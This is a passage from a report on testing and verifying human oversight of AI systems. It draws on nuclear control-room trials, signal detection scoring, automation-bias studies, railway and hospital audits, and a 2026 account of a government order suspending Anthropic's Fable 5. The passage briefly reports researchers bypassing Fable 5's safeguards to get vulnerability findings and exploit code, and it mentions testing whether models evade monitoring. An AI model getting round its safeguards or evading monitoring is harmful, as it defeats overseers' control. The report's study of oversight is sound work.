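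The plant begins by choosing scenarios, which must include every human action that its safety analysis depends on. In its human factors review guide, NUREG-0711, the NRC asks for high workload and sudden changes in workload, such as a burst of signals after a quiet period. The plant should include night shifts, noise and poor lighting as far as it can. It should also design some situations to provoke mistakes, so the testers can see whether the crew notices and recovers. It may not fill the test with textbook accidents, or drop a scenario because it is hard to set up.

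One of the NRC's examples of a hard diagnosis is a broken tube in a steam generator when the radiation monitors that would reveal it have also failed. The crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. The written procedures may help with the symptoms, but the operators have to work out the cause from their understanding of the plant.

For the valve, a demanding scenario might start at 3 a.m. with the smallest permitted crew. A tester playing the grid dispatcher calls just before the cooling alarm sounds, and a second, less urgent alarm follows a few minutes later. The tester follows a script so that every crew gets the same call. If the route to the valve passes through a contaminated area, the response time includes putting on protective clothing.

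Participants in the simulator should be licensed operators who resemble the plant's staff in experience and age. The plant may not use its best crews, anyone from the design organisation, or anyone who took part in an earlier evaluation. Participants get the same training as ordinary operators and no special practice in the test scenarios. The team that runs the trial must never have worked on the design, although it may belong to the same company. It must first try out the whole test on people who will not take part in the real one.

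The plant decides in advance what counts as a pass. It could require each crew to open the valve within 30 minutes, but a limit of 25 minutes would be easier to defend, because the NRC wants a margin of error in case performance varies more in service than in the trial. The testers also record when each operator noticed the alarm and how heavy the workload felt, which helps to explain the result but doesn't affect whether the crew passes.

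Suppose two of six crews are late because they confuse the cooling alarm with a similar-sounding one. The plant has to resolve the problem before the NRC accepts the design. Its engineers check other alarms for the same fault, change the sound, and usually repeat the kind of test that revealed the problem, since the new sound may resemble a third alarm. If every crew finishes in time but reports an uncomfortable workload, the plant may be able to leave the design unchanged, but it must justify doing so.

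Even a well-run trial has limits that more realism can't remove. Operators, like the surgical teams, may try harder than usual when they know they are being watched. Nobody loses money when a crew shuts down a simulated reactor, so the trial leaves out the conflict between production and safety that a real crew may feel. The NRC requires plants to document limitations like these and their implications.

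### How much a small trial proves

If operators fail a task with probability *p*, they succeed in all of *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A perfect score supports a failure rate below *p* with 95% confidence when this probability is below 5%. This requires 29 straight successes to show a failure rate below 10%, and 299 to show one below 1%.

A single failure considerably increases the number of trials needed. The table gives the minimum needed to support each conclusion at the same confidence level.

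| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 10% | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

Few plants could put 29 separate crews through one scenario. If six crews each open the valve in time once, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%. A plant with six crews could give each crew five scenarios and count 30 trials, but a crew that is weak in one scenario is probably weak in others. If results from the same crew have a correlation of 0.3, 30 successes count as about 14 independent ones after the usual correction, which would support a failure rate below about 20%.

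Recording how long each crew takes provides more information than recording only whether it passes. Suppose the six crews take 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three, and the limit is 30. If times follow a normal distribution, these results are enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of crews would be late. But the calculation is unreliable if an occasional crew misdiagnoses the fault completely and never goes to the valve, because six ordinary times would not reveal that possibility.

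A strict test also rejects many acceptable crews. Operators who fail 5% of the time are well inside a 10% limit, but they have only a 23% chance of a perfect score in 29 trials. A firm that falls short will want to try again, so the regulator has to know about every attempt. If operators fail 10% of the time, a firm that can run the whole 29-trial test 15 times has about an even chance of getting at least one perfect score to submit.

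### Checklists and experiments for AI oversight

European regulators will have to decide how much of this testing to ask for when a rule requires "effective" human oversight of an AI system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

An auditor with a checklist would confirm, for instance, that somebody has told the overseer about automation bias and that a stop button exists. This is quick and cheap, and firms already know how to prepare for it. But an overseer who knows about automation bias and has a stop button can still approve everything. Adding items on the overseer's skills, the length of shifts and the layout of the screen doesn't solve the problem, because the list could go on indefinitely.

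In an experiment, overseers would watch the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs and intervened correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve. It also requires people who can design and interpret such studies, often more than one study, and perhaps a repeat whenever the system or the staff change. The results may not transfer to other settings, since vigilance over hours matters for someone supervising a driverless car, while someone reviewing credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. Langer and colleagues suggest combining experiments with checklists, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

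Their position paper gives no figures on cost, but experiments do go wrong easily. In *Think Before You Accept*, a randomised study from 2026, students judged eight AI writing suggestions, four of them flawed. Because of a configuration error, students in one condition who wanted to accept some of the suggestions could select just one, so the paper uses that condition only as a rough baseline. The NRC's pilot test is meant to catch such errors.

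The objection about transfer seems weaker than the one about cost. Nuclear plants differ too, so the NRC has each applicant test its own control room with people like its own operators. An employer that uses AI to rank job candidates could likewise test its own recruiters on its own screens, without needing to know whether the result held for radiologists.

Experiments, like checklists, would fail to verify compliance with some oversight duties. Researchers can count missed errors only if they know which outputs were wrong. As Langer and colleagues point out, fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, so researchers may not agree on whether a ranking is wrong if it is fair under one definition but not another.

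### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to escalate

When experimenters know which outputs are faulty, signal detection theory is a standard way to score an overseer. A *hit* is a faulty output that the overseer catches, and a *false alarm* is a sound output that the overseer wrongly stops. The rates of hits and false alarms are used to estimate the overseer's *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and their *threshold*, which is how much evidence they want before acting.

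Suppose a developer gives Maria, the overloaded alert reviewer, 1,000 test alerts, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. In a quiet week she escalates 40 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the harmless ones, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity is *z*(hit rate) minus *z*(false-alarm rate), which is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The threshold is half the sum of the two *z* values with the sign reversed, which is −(0.84 − 1.28) / 2 = 0.22. A positive threshold means that she is reluctant to escalate, and zero would mean that she leans neither way.

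In a busy week she catches only 25 of the 50. The hit rate alone can't explain why, but the false alarms can.

| Maria's week | Dangerous alerts escalated, of 50 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 950 | Sensitivity | Threshold | Alerts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 40 | 95 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 89.5% |
| Busy, and more reluctant to escalate | 25 | 16 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 95.9% |
| Busy, and less able to tell alerts apart | 25 | 95 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 88.0% |

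If the overseer has become reluctant to escalate, her employer could tell her to escalate more readily or make escalation less work. If she can no longer tell the alerts apart, she needs more time or better information, and telling her to escalate more would mainly produce false alarms.

Accuracy alone is a poor pass criterion, as the last column shows. Maria's accuracy is highest in the week when she is reluctant to escalate and misses half the dangerous alerts. A reviewer who never escalated anything would score 95%.

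The share of dangerous alerts in the test also affects the results. Suppose a reviewer with Maria's sensitivity tries to make as few wrong calls as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. When half the alerts are dangerous, the best threshold gives a hit rate of 86%. When one in 20 is dangerous, the hit rate is 37%, and when one in 1,000 is, it is about 1%. The reviewer can tell dangerous alerts from harmless ones equally well in all three cases, but flags fewer after learning that nearly all alerts are harmless. A developer can counter this by making clear that a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Even so, a test with many dangerous alerts will tend to overstate how well people catch them at work, where they are rare.

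### What happens when people check AI output

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment closest to a busy professional's work. In it, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in front of them. In each round they did half the images under time pressure.

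The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time.

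The 7% is easy to misread because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. Twenty-eight experts and 20 images make 560 estimates, so 7% is about 39. If, say, the expert had been right and the AI wrong in 112 of the 560, wrong advice would have led experts to abandon a correct answer in 35% of those cases. But some of the 39 may be ordinary inconsistency, because people don't always give the same estimate when they see an image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure this.

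Rosbach and colleagues also modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The weights were nearly equal, but the expert's was slightly larger, even under time pressure. With equal weights, an expert who had said 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would end near 30%, above the 25% line. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

A much larger experiment tested whether people correct fewer errors when correcting takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) had 2,784 American crowd workers check AI suggestions for carbon dioxide figures taken from tables in company reports. They randomly varied whether a participant who rejected a figure had to supply the right one, whether accurate work earned a bonus, and whether the first three of the 10 suggestions were right or wrong.

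Participants who had to supply the right figure made somewhat fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect, and early mistakes by the AI did not clearly change how people treated later suggestions. Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with sceptical people catching more errors. But Beck and colleagues measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so hiring sceptics might help less than the result suggests.

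Firms often ask for a written reason when a reviewer overrides a system but not when the reviewer agrees, which makes agreement the easier choice. One remedy listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is to require a reason for agreement too. This removes the imbalance but adds work for a reviewer who may already be short of time.

Evidence on incentives is mixed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying people for correct answers made them more likely to override AI advice and more accurate when they had it, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite. Those paid were still less willing to admit uncertainty than people who had seen no advice. The tasks differed from the one Beck and colleagues used, so a firm would have to test whether a bonus improves its own reviewers' work.

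It is also uncertain how far results from crowd workers apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks suited to their work, while five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, who earn more by finishing quickly. A lack of incentive may explain much of the bias, as the survey suggests, but then the bonus in the larger experiment should have helped more than it did. The pathologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and some still abandoned correct answers.

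Overseers may not have time to check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which four groups of three experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others concentrated on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistake the AI seemed to make. The workshops had no control condition and can't show which approach catches more errors. But they suggest that an employer who asks for oversight should also decide what to leave unchecked, because otherwise each overseer will decide alone.

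None of these studies reproduces the hardest part of the job, which is staying alert through hundreds of correct outputs and then noticing a wrong one. In the pathology experiment, the AI was substantially wrong on about half the images. Errors that common should be easier to find, according to the calculation for Maria, so overseers of a reliable system may well do worse than the participants did.

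### Do oversight mandates work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the requirement does harm, because it reassures the public about a system that nobody is effectively checking and lets the agency blame the person overseeing it. An experiment he published with Yiling Chen in 2019 is consistent with his doubts about human oversight. Participants made pretrial decisions with and without an algorithm's risk score, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions in some conditions.

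Sarah Sterz and colleagues replied in 2024, in effect, that oversight fails when certain conditions are missing, and that designers can supply those conditions. Faas and colleagues summarise the four conditions as the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. Maria has the first if her stop command works. With 400 alerts in a shift, she probably lacks the second, and by the seventh hour she may also lack the third.

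Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) developed this position in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, after a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they treat monitoring as a signal detection task. They also wrote a template for documenting who watches a system and what that person can see and may do. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that each of two designated overseers might leave the work to the other.

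That is useful to discover on paper, but nobody measured whether overseers caught more errors after their employers had filled in the template. Gaube and colleagues also concede to Green that oversight can create an illusion of control, that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, and that regulators still lack good tests of compliance. The replies to Green are not independent of one another, because Markus Langer co-wrote the 2024 paper, the Dagstuhl framework, the workshop study and the paper on compliance testing.

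The experiments support Green on the point that matters most to a regulator: assigning a person to check a system is no evidence that the person will catch its errors. They also support his critics, because a change as small as an extra field on a form affected how many errors people let through. If small changes can make oversight worse, better design can presumably improve it. The results cannot show that oversight is adequate in any particular job, because the experiments compare average performance between conditions, whereas a control-room validation compares each crew with a limit set in advance.

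The pathology experiment also doesn't establish whether the human checker is worth having, because its main comparison is between experts with AI and the same experts without it. A regulator who relies on oversight as a safeguard would want to compare experts using the AI with the AI alone, since a checker who reverses as many correct outputs as wrong ones adds cost without improving safety.

Laboratory experiments cannot test Green's claim that mandates make agencies careless, because it concerns how institutions behave. But his remedy is close to what his critics want. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting the system. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct evaluation.

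### The missing standards

Formal standards could turn that principle into a test that an inspector can apply. Langer and colleagues named two projects under way in 2025. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, were writing a framework for trustworthy AI that covers oversight. The international bodies ISO and IEC had document 42105 at the committee draft stage, when national members comment on an early text. Whether either project is now finished is unconfirmed.

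The European standard will probably matter more in law, because a provider that follows a standard accepted by the Commission is presumed to meet the requirement that standard covers. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, firms could defend almost any arrangement as compliant, especially if they explain it only afterwards. Firms could do the same under a standard that merely repeated the law's wording as a checklist.

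A standard for AI oversight could instead follow the NRC's guide, which prescribes how to test a control room without setting one response time for every plant. The standard could require a firm to test ordinary staff at their busiest hour, set the acceptable rates of hits and false alarms beforehand, and report every attempt. It could also adapt the NRC's rule for modifications to decide when a test should be repeated. A plant may skip validation after a minor change that is unlikely to affect workload or errors, and a firm could do the same after a minor software update.

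Making dangerous alerts realistically rare would greatly lengthen a trial. If a careful review takes three minutes, a reviewer can work through 29 dangerous test alerts in about an hour and a half. If only one alert in 20 is dangerous, as in Maria's test, those 29 come with 551 harmless ones and the trial takes 29 hours. At one in 1,000, it takes 1,450 hours, most of a working year. This is another reason to hide the test alerts among the reviewer's ordinary work.

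## Inspections, unannounced tests and outside observation

American railways have run unannounced tests during ordinary work for decades. A supervisor turns a signal red when the line ahead is empty and watches from the trackside to see whether the train stops. The driver doesn't know it is a test and is as busy or tired as on any other shift. Unlike a simulator trial, the test gives direct evidence of how the driver performs on the job, at least for the few minutes the supervisor is watching.

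### Testing train drivers without warning

The Federal Railroad Administration requires railways to run such tests under section 217.9 of its rules. A common one concerns restricted speed, at which a driver must be able to stop within half the distance they can see ahead. The tester puts a light banner across the rails beyond a bend and waits out of sight. The driver passes by stopping short of the banner, and hitting it hurts nobody. Testers also measure speed with a radar gun, or watch whether a worker who has moved a track switch locks it afterwards.

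The tester supplies the cue, so nobody has to wait for a real obstruction, which might take years to appear on any one bend. There is no equivalent test for the 737 MAX anti-ice switch, because an airline can't produce a patch of dry air on demand.

Failing a test is a breach of the railway's own operating rules, whether or not anyone was at risk. Under the separate rules on drivers' certificates, a driver who runs past a stop signal in a properly conducted test loses the certificate, just as if the signal had been real, typically for 30 days the first time. Those rules also call for at least one unannounced test of each driver every year.

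The testers are usually the railway's own managers, and some tests are much easier to pass than others. Suppose two supervisors must each carry out 40 tests a month. One stands in a yard at ten in the morning, checks that people are wearing safety glasses, and records 40 passes. The other spends several nights beside a bend with a banner and records 36 passes and four failures. The railway can truthfully report a 95% pass rate, even though drivers failed 10% of the tests that could have revealed a collision risk.

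The federal rule requires a railway's written programme to cover the various conditions in which it operates and to put particular emphasis on the rules whose breach causes the most accidents. Testers must be qualified in what they test. They must record the date, time, place and result of each test, and larger railways must review the results regularly. An inspector can sort these records by time to see whether tests cluster on weekday mornings. The rule sets no minimum pass rate, which seems right, because a railway that had to reach 98% would run more tests that are easy to pass, such as checks for safety glasses.

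Trackside testers can't see some of what a driver does. In September 2008, a commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been sending text messages, against his employer's rules. A supervisor beside the track can't see a phone in the driver's hand, and a supervisor riding in the cab won't see one either, because the driver will put it away.

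### Measuring workload in pipeline control rooms

Gas pipeline controllers work at screens, sometimes hundreds of miles from the pipe, and respond when the pressure or flow goes wrong. Section 192.631 of the federal pipeline rules requires pipeline companies to check whether controllers have enough time to answer alarms, rather than test whether they answer them.

The firm must monitor the content and volume of "general activity" that each controller handles, to make sure controllers have "sufficient time to analyze and react to incoming alarms". It must do this at least once each calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months, and fix the deficiencies it finds. Gas distributors with fewer than 250,000 customer connections are exempt from this part of the rule.

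The words "general activity" matter because alarms are only part of a controller's workload. Suppose that in one busy hour a controller gets 12 alarms that take two minutes each and 15 telephone calls of a minute and a half, and spends 10 minutes making log entries. The alarms take up 24 minutes, or 40% of the hour, and a firm that counted only those would conclude that the controller had plenty of spare time. With the calls and log entries, the total is 56.5 minutes. If a serious alarm then needed five minutes of thought, the controller would have to decide which other work to set aside.

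A firm breaches this paragraph if it skips the review, does it late or leaves a known deficiency uncorrected. A controller's missed alarm is not in itself a breach by the firm. Federal and state inspectors can demand the firm's procedures and the records showing it followed them, so they mostly check the firm's observations and rarely make their own.

The rule is weak because it prescribes neither a method of measuring workload nor a maximum. A firm can technically comply by observing its controllers during a quiet week in May, and learn nothing about how they would manage on a January night when demand for gas is highest. An average over the whole year also hides the busiest hours. To judge feasibility, an inspector would have to ask about the worst hours and why the firm thinks its controllers could cope with them.

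### Walking through a task offshore

Inspectors can also check compliance in person. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sends inspectors to oil and gas platforms in the North Sea. *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (HSE, 2021) sets out how they inspect tasks that could affect whether a major accident happens.

The inspector begins onshore by reviewing the firm's working-hours records, alarm data, critical-task analyses and any staffing studies. On the platform, the inspector picks one or two critical tasks and asks for a detailed "walk-through-talk-through", in which a worker goes to the equipment and explains each step. The inspector can then see whether the label on a valve matches the procedure, whether the worker can reach the handle, and whether people follow the described order of steps.

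The guide also lists workload questions for inspectors to ask, covering whether the control room is ever empty because the operator has a task elsewhere, who covers breaks and sickness, and whether anyone has two jobs that could conflict in an emergency. One of its examples is a production supervisor who stands in for a control room operator. The supervisor may be out of practice at the desk and may not be able to supervise anyone while working there.

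If a firm relies on a person instead of an automatic system to answer an alarm, HSE expects an analysis showing that the person can do it reliably. The written response should give the cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the action and the time allowed. The time allowed is missing from the binding text of the anti-ice directive and from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

Inspectors score what they find from 10, for exemplary, to 60, for unacceptable. A firm that scores 30 is "broadly compliant" and can expect a letter or a verbal warning. At 40 or 50 it can expect a letter or a formal enforcement notice, and at 60 a notice or prosecution. The overall score can't be better than the worst individual finding, and two or three scores of 30 point strongly to a 40 overall. HSE says there is no formula for adding up the gaps, so inspectors use their judgement.

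Most failures in these inspections are management failures, such as a task that nobody analysed or a staffing level that nobody can justify. This makes sense because one visit can cover so little. If a platform has 60 critical tasks and people do six of them badly, an inspector who picks two at random will miss all six about 81% of the time. An inspector who asks how the firm analyses its tasks can learn something about all 60. HSE directs visits to the firms with the largest apparent gaps, so the scores don't describe the average platform.

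A walk-through is good evidence of adoption and some evidence of feasibility. It is weak evidence of performance, because the worker has no other alarms to deal with and has had time to prepare. The firm knows the inspector is coming because it has sent the documents and arranged a permit for the inspector's camera.

### How much people change when someone is watching

Hospitals have measured how much an observer's presence affects hand hygiene. Cleaning one's hands before touching a patient takes a few seconds, comes up dozens of times in a shift, is easy to skip when busy, and leaves no evidence for an inspector to find later. In these respects it is much like switching off the anti-ice. Hospitals normally check it by sending an auditor to stand in the ward and watch.

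*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) used the electronic dispensers on two wards of a Toronto hospital to measure the Hawthorne effect, the tendency to behave differently when someone is watching, in this case an auditor. Staff used hallway dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of the auditor's sight at the same time.

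The rate of dispenser use in the few minutes before an auditor arrived was also about 1.5 an hour, so staff had no useful warning of the visit and changed their behaviour when they saw the auditor. The dispensers counted uses but could not detect whether anyone needed to clean their hands, so the comparison measures activity, not compliance.

In *Do physicians clean their hands?* (2016), Kovacs-Litman and colleagues trained observers whose purpose the staff did not know, and compared their records with those of the ordinary auditors at another Toronto hospital. The covert observers saw people clean their hands on 799 of the 1,597 occasions that called for it (50.0%). Over the same period, the auditors recorded 2,769 of 3,309 (83.7%). Some of the gap may come from the two groups being in different places or judging doubtful cases differently, but probably not all of it.

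A regulator is most concerned with how often people did not act, which visible auditors put at 16% of occasions and hidden auditors at 50%. If the action always works when people perform it, the remaining risk is about three times the risk calculated from the official, visible audits.

The same study suggests that scaling down the official figures wouldn't correct them, because the audits overstated compliance more for nurses than for doctors. Nurses did better than doctors in front of the auditors (85.8% against 73.2%), but worse when they didn't know anyone was watching (45.1% against 54.2%). A hospital that used its audits to decide who needed more training would have picked the wrong group. Presumably the nurses were better at recognising the auditors, who spend their days on the nurses' wards.

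Hidden observers are an obvious remedy, but they are difficult to use. They need a plausible reason to be in the room, and they will lose their cover as staff get to know them. The employer has to deceive its own staff, who may trust it less afterwards, and employment or privacy law in some countries may prohibit this. An observer who sees a surgeon about to touch a wound with dirty hands must also choose between speaking up, which would reveal the observer's role, and letting it happen.

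Random timing involves no deception and is cheaper, though an inspector still has to turn up at four in the morning and will often find nothing to observe. It prevents a firm from putting its best people on duty for the visit, but it can't prevent staff from changing their behaviour once the auditor is there, as happened in Toronto. Railway testers avoid this by staying out of sight as well as coming unannounced, which works until one crew warns the next by radio.

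### Watching people oversee AI

An inspector could spend a day beside Maria, the reviewer with 400 alerts in a shift, to see how she works. Maria would probably read more carefully than usual. A nurse can clean her hands every time while an auditor watches, because it takes only seconds, but Maria would need another 12 hours to read every alert carefully. The inspector would therefore see her either skim alerts or build up a backlog, and should record both.

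Very few published studies have observed overseers in an ordinary job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors' job included overseeing an AI assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved. They read the conversations afterwards, so they couldn't stop a bad answer before a student saw it.

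A researcher sat silently in twelve weekly meetings and took notes instead of making recordings, to keep the discussion natural. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended two workshops. None of the researchers belonged to the team that ran the course, which may have made it easier for tutors to complain.

Tutors complained that the work was boring, tedious and "like a chore", and one eventually stopped wanting to read the conversations. The hours were manageable, but it bothered tutors that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. For most of the term the comments didn't, because the lecturer first wanted to see how good the comments were. The researchers used them to revise the assistant's instructions once, in the ninth week. They also gave the tutors a new interface with a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with colleagues.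 Tutors liked both features but remained unsure whether their work mattered.

Tutors contradicted one another, and one tutor noticed that they had treated a behaviour as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, so, as Faas and colleagues point out, there was no standard for counting missed errors. Tutors were also passing conversations to each other through private channels before the sharing page existed. An auditor would not have learned about this part of the oversight from the official procedure.

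Tutors valued the filter because it let them concentrate on the most interesting conversations. At the minimum rate of 40 reviews a week, they would read only 480 of the students' 2,493 interactions over twelve weeks. If they choose what to read by interest, they may consistently miss serious mistakes in dull conversations. A firm could keep most of the benefit by letting overseers choose some cases and assigning the rest at random.

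Faas and colleagues studied what the work was like and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. The group was also tiny, and the tutors had no deadline like Maria's. Still, the researchers found tutors losing interest in oversight within weeks, under a workload they described as tolerable. The laboratory experiments on overseers were too short to show this.

### Letting outsiders in

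Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose AI models directly. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

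The AI Office has the power to test the model. Such tests could show whether the model tries to evade monitoring, but not whether anyone reads the resulting alerts. To learn that, the office would need either staffing and queue figures, which it can request in writing, or an observer on site. It is unconfirmed whether the office has used its testing power yet.

On 12 September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. It is unconfirmed whether evaluators have started at either company. How well the arrangement works would depend heavily on terms that would have to be settled first, such as whether evaluators can move around freely, whom they report to, and what they may publish.

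American nuclear plants have had a similar arrangement since the late 1970s. The NRC stations resident inspectors at each plant and requires the plant to give them an office and immediate access. Staff may not tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. This rule is a modest safeguard against the effect that the Toronto dispensers recorded. The NRC also limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, to keep inspectors from growing too close to the people there.

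An AI developer serious about embedded evaluators could adopt all of this fairly cheaply. An evaluator who is there every day has one advantage over a visitor, because staff can't stay on their best behaviour for a year. The evaluator could also visit the alert desk during the week when a new model goes into testing, which an annual auditor would probably miss. But the NRC pays its inspectors and the plant can't send them away, whereas a developer can withdraw an evaluator's invitation.

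### The order to suspend Fable 5

Outsiders can sometimes verify compliance remotely. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models, and a software developer timed the cutoff from his own computer.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

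At 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to an unnamed source in an Axios report relayed by Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. The source said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic did not withdraw the models in that time and asked what the threat was.

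Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Commerce Department imposed an export control through what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called the step unprecedented.

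Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to switch them off for Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the firm had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. In the terms used for operators, the narrower action the government had ordered was not feasible in the time available, so the firm took a broader one.

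The events of that evening are unusually well documented. Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces a notice from Anthropic's status page dated 8:50 p.m. Washington time. At 9:26 p.m., Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Anthropic's models, told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

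Willison (2026) reported in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that he could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. He then ran a script that sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58, and the next attempt, at 9:59, returned an error message that Fable 5 was not available.

The model kept answering at least one customer for more than an hour after the notice that access had been suspended, and for over four and a half hours after the order arrived. There is no reason to suspect bad faith, since a firm can't cut off so many customers at once. But like the federal agencies that marked firewalls as "patched", the firm announced an action it had decided on but not yet completed. Willison's simple check was enough to reveal this. His script covered only one account, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

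Outsiders found it harder to judge the scope of the order. Some organisations, including the network company Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to an earlier version called Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join the same programme, learned that it would not get access. Anthropic had said that the order did not affect its other models, but Mayer Brown describes it as covering the firm's "Mythos and Fable models", which could be read more widely. Someone who saw Cisco using the preview would need the exact wording of the letter to know whether that use breached the order.

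On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the restrictions, allowing Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

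The evidence on whether the suspension reduced any hazard comes mostly from Anthropic, which objected to it. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including small and older ones, could write the same demonstration code. If so, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 was suspended. The government has published no assessment that would let anyone check these claims. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the government's export-control bureau told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

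Compliance with the public part of the order was nevertheless easy to verify. Millions of people could see whether Fable 5 answered, and the firm had to act only once. Because the model would stay off until somebody turned it back on, a single failed request at 9:59 p.m. was good evidence for the following minutes too. Maria's compliance is harder to verify because nobody outside her firm can see her screen and she has to act again with each alert. An observer who watches her deal properly with one alert learns almost nothing about how she will handle the next, which may arrive when she has 30 others waiting.

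The order also applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The letter of 26 June exempted them for Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. A customer with a script could not test whether those employees had lost access while the order covered them. To check, the Commerce Department would have needed Anthropic's own record of who had used the models and when.

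## Logs and continuous monitoring

A *log* is a record that a machine or program writes automatically while people work, such as Anthropic's record of who used its models. It covers every occasion, including those when no inspector is present. A log can therefore be direct evidence of performance, but only if it contains every fact needed to decide whether somebody acted in time, and often one of those facts is missing.

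### How airlines monitor ordinary flights

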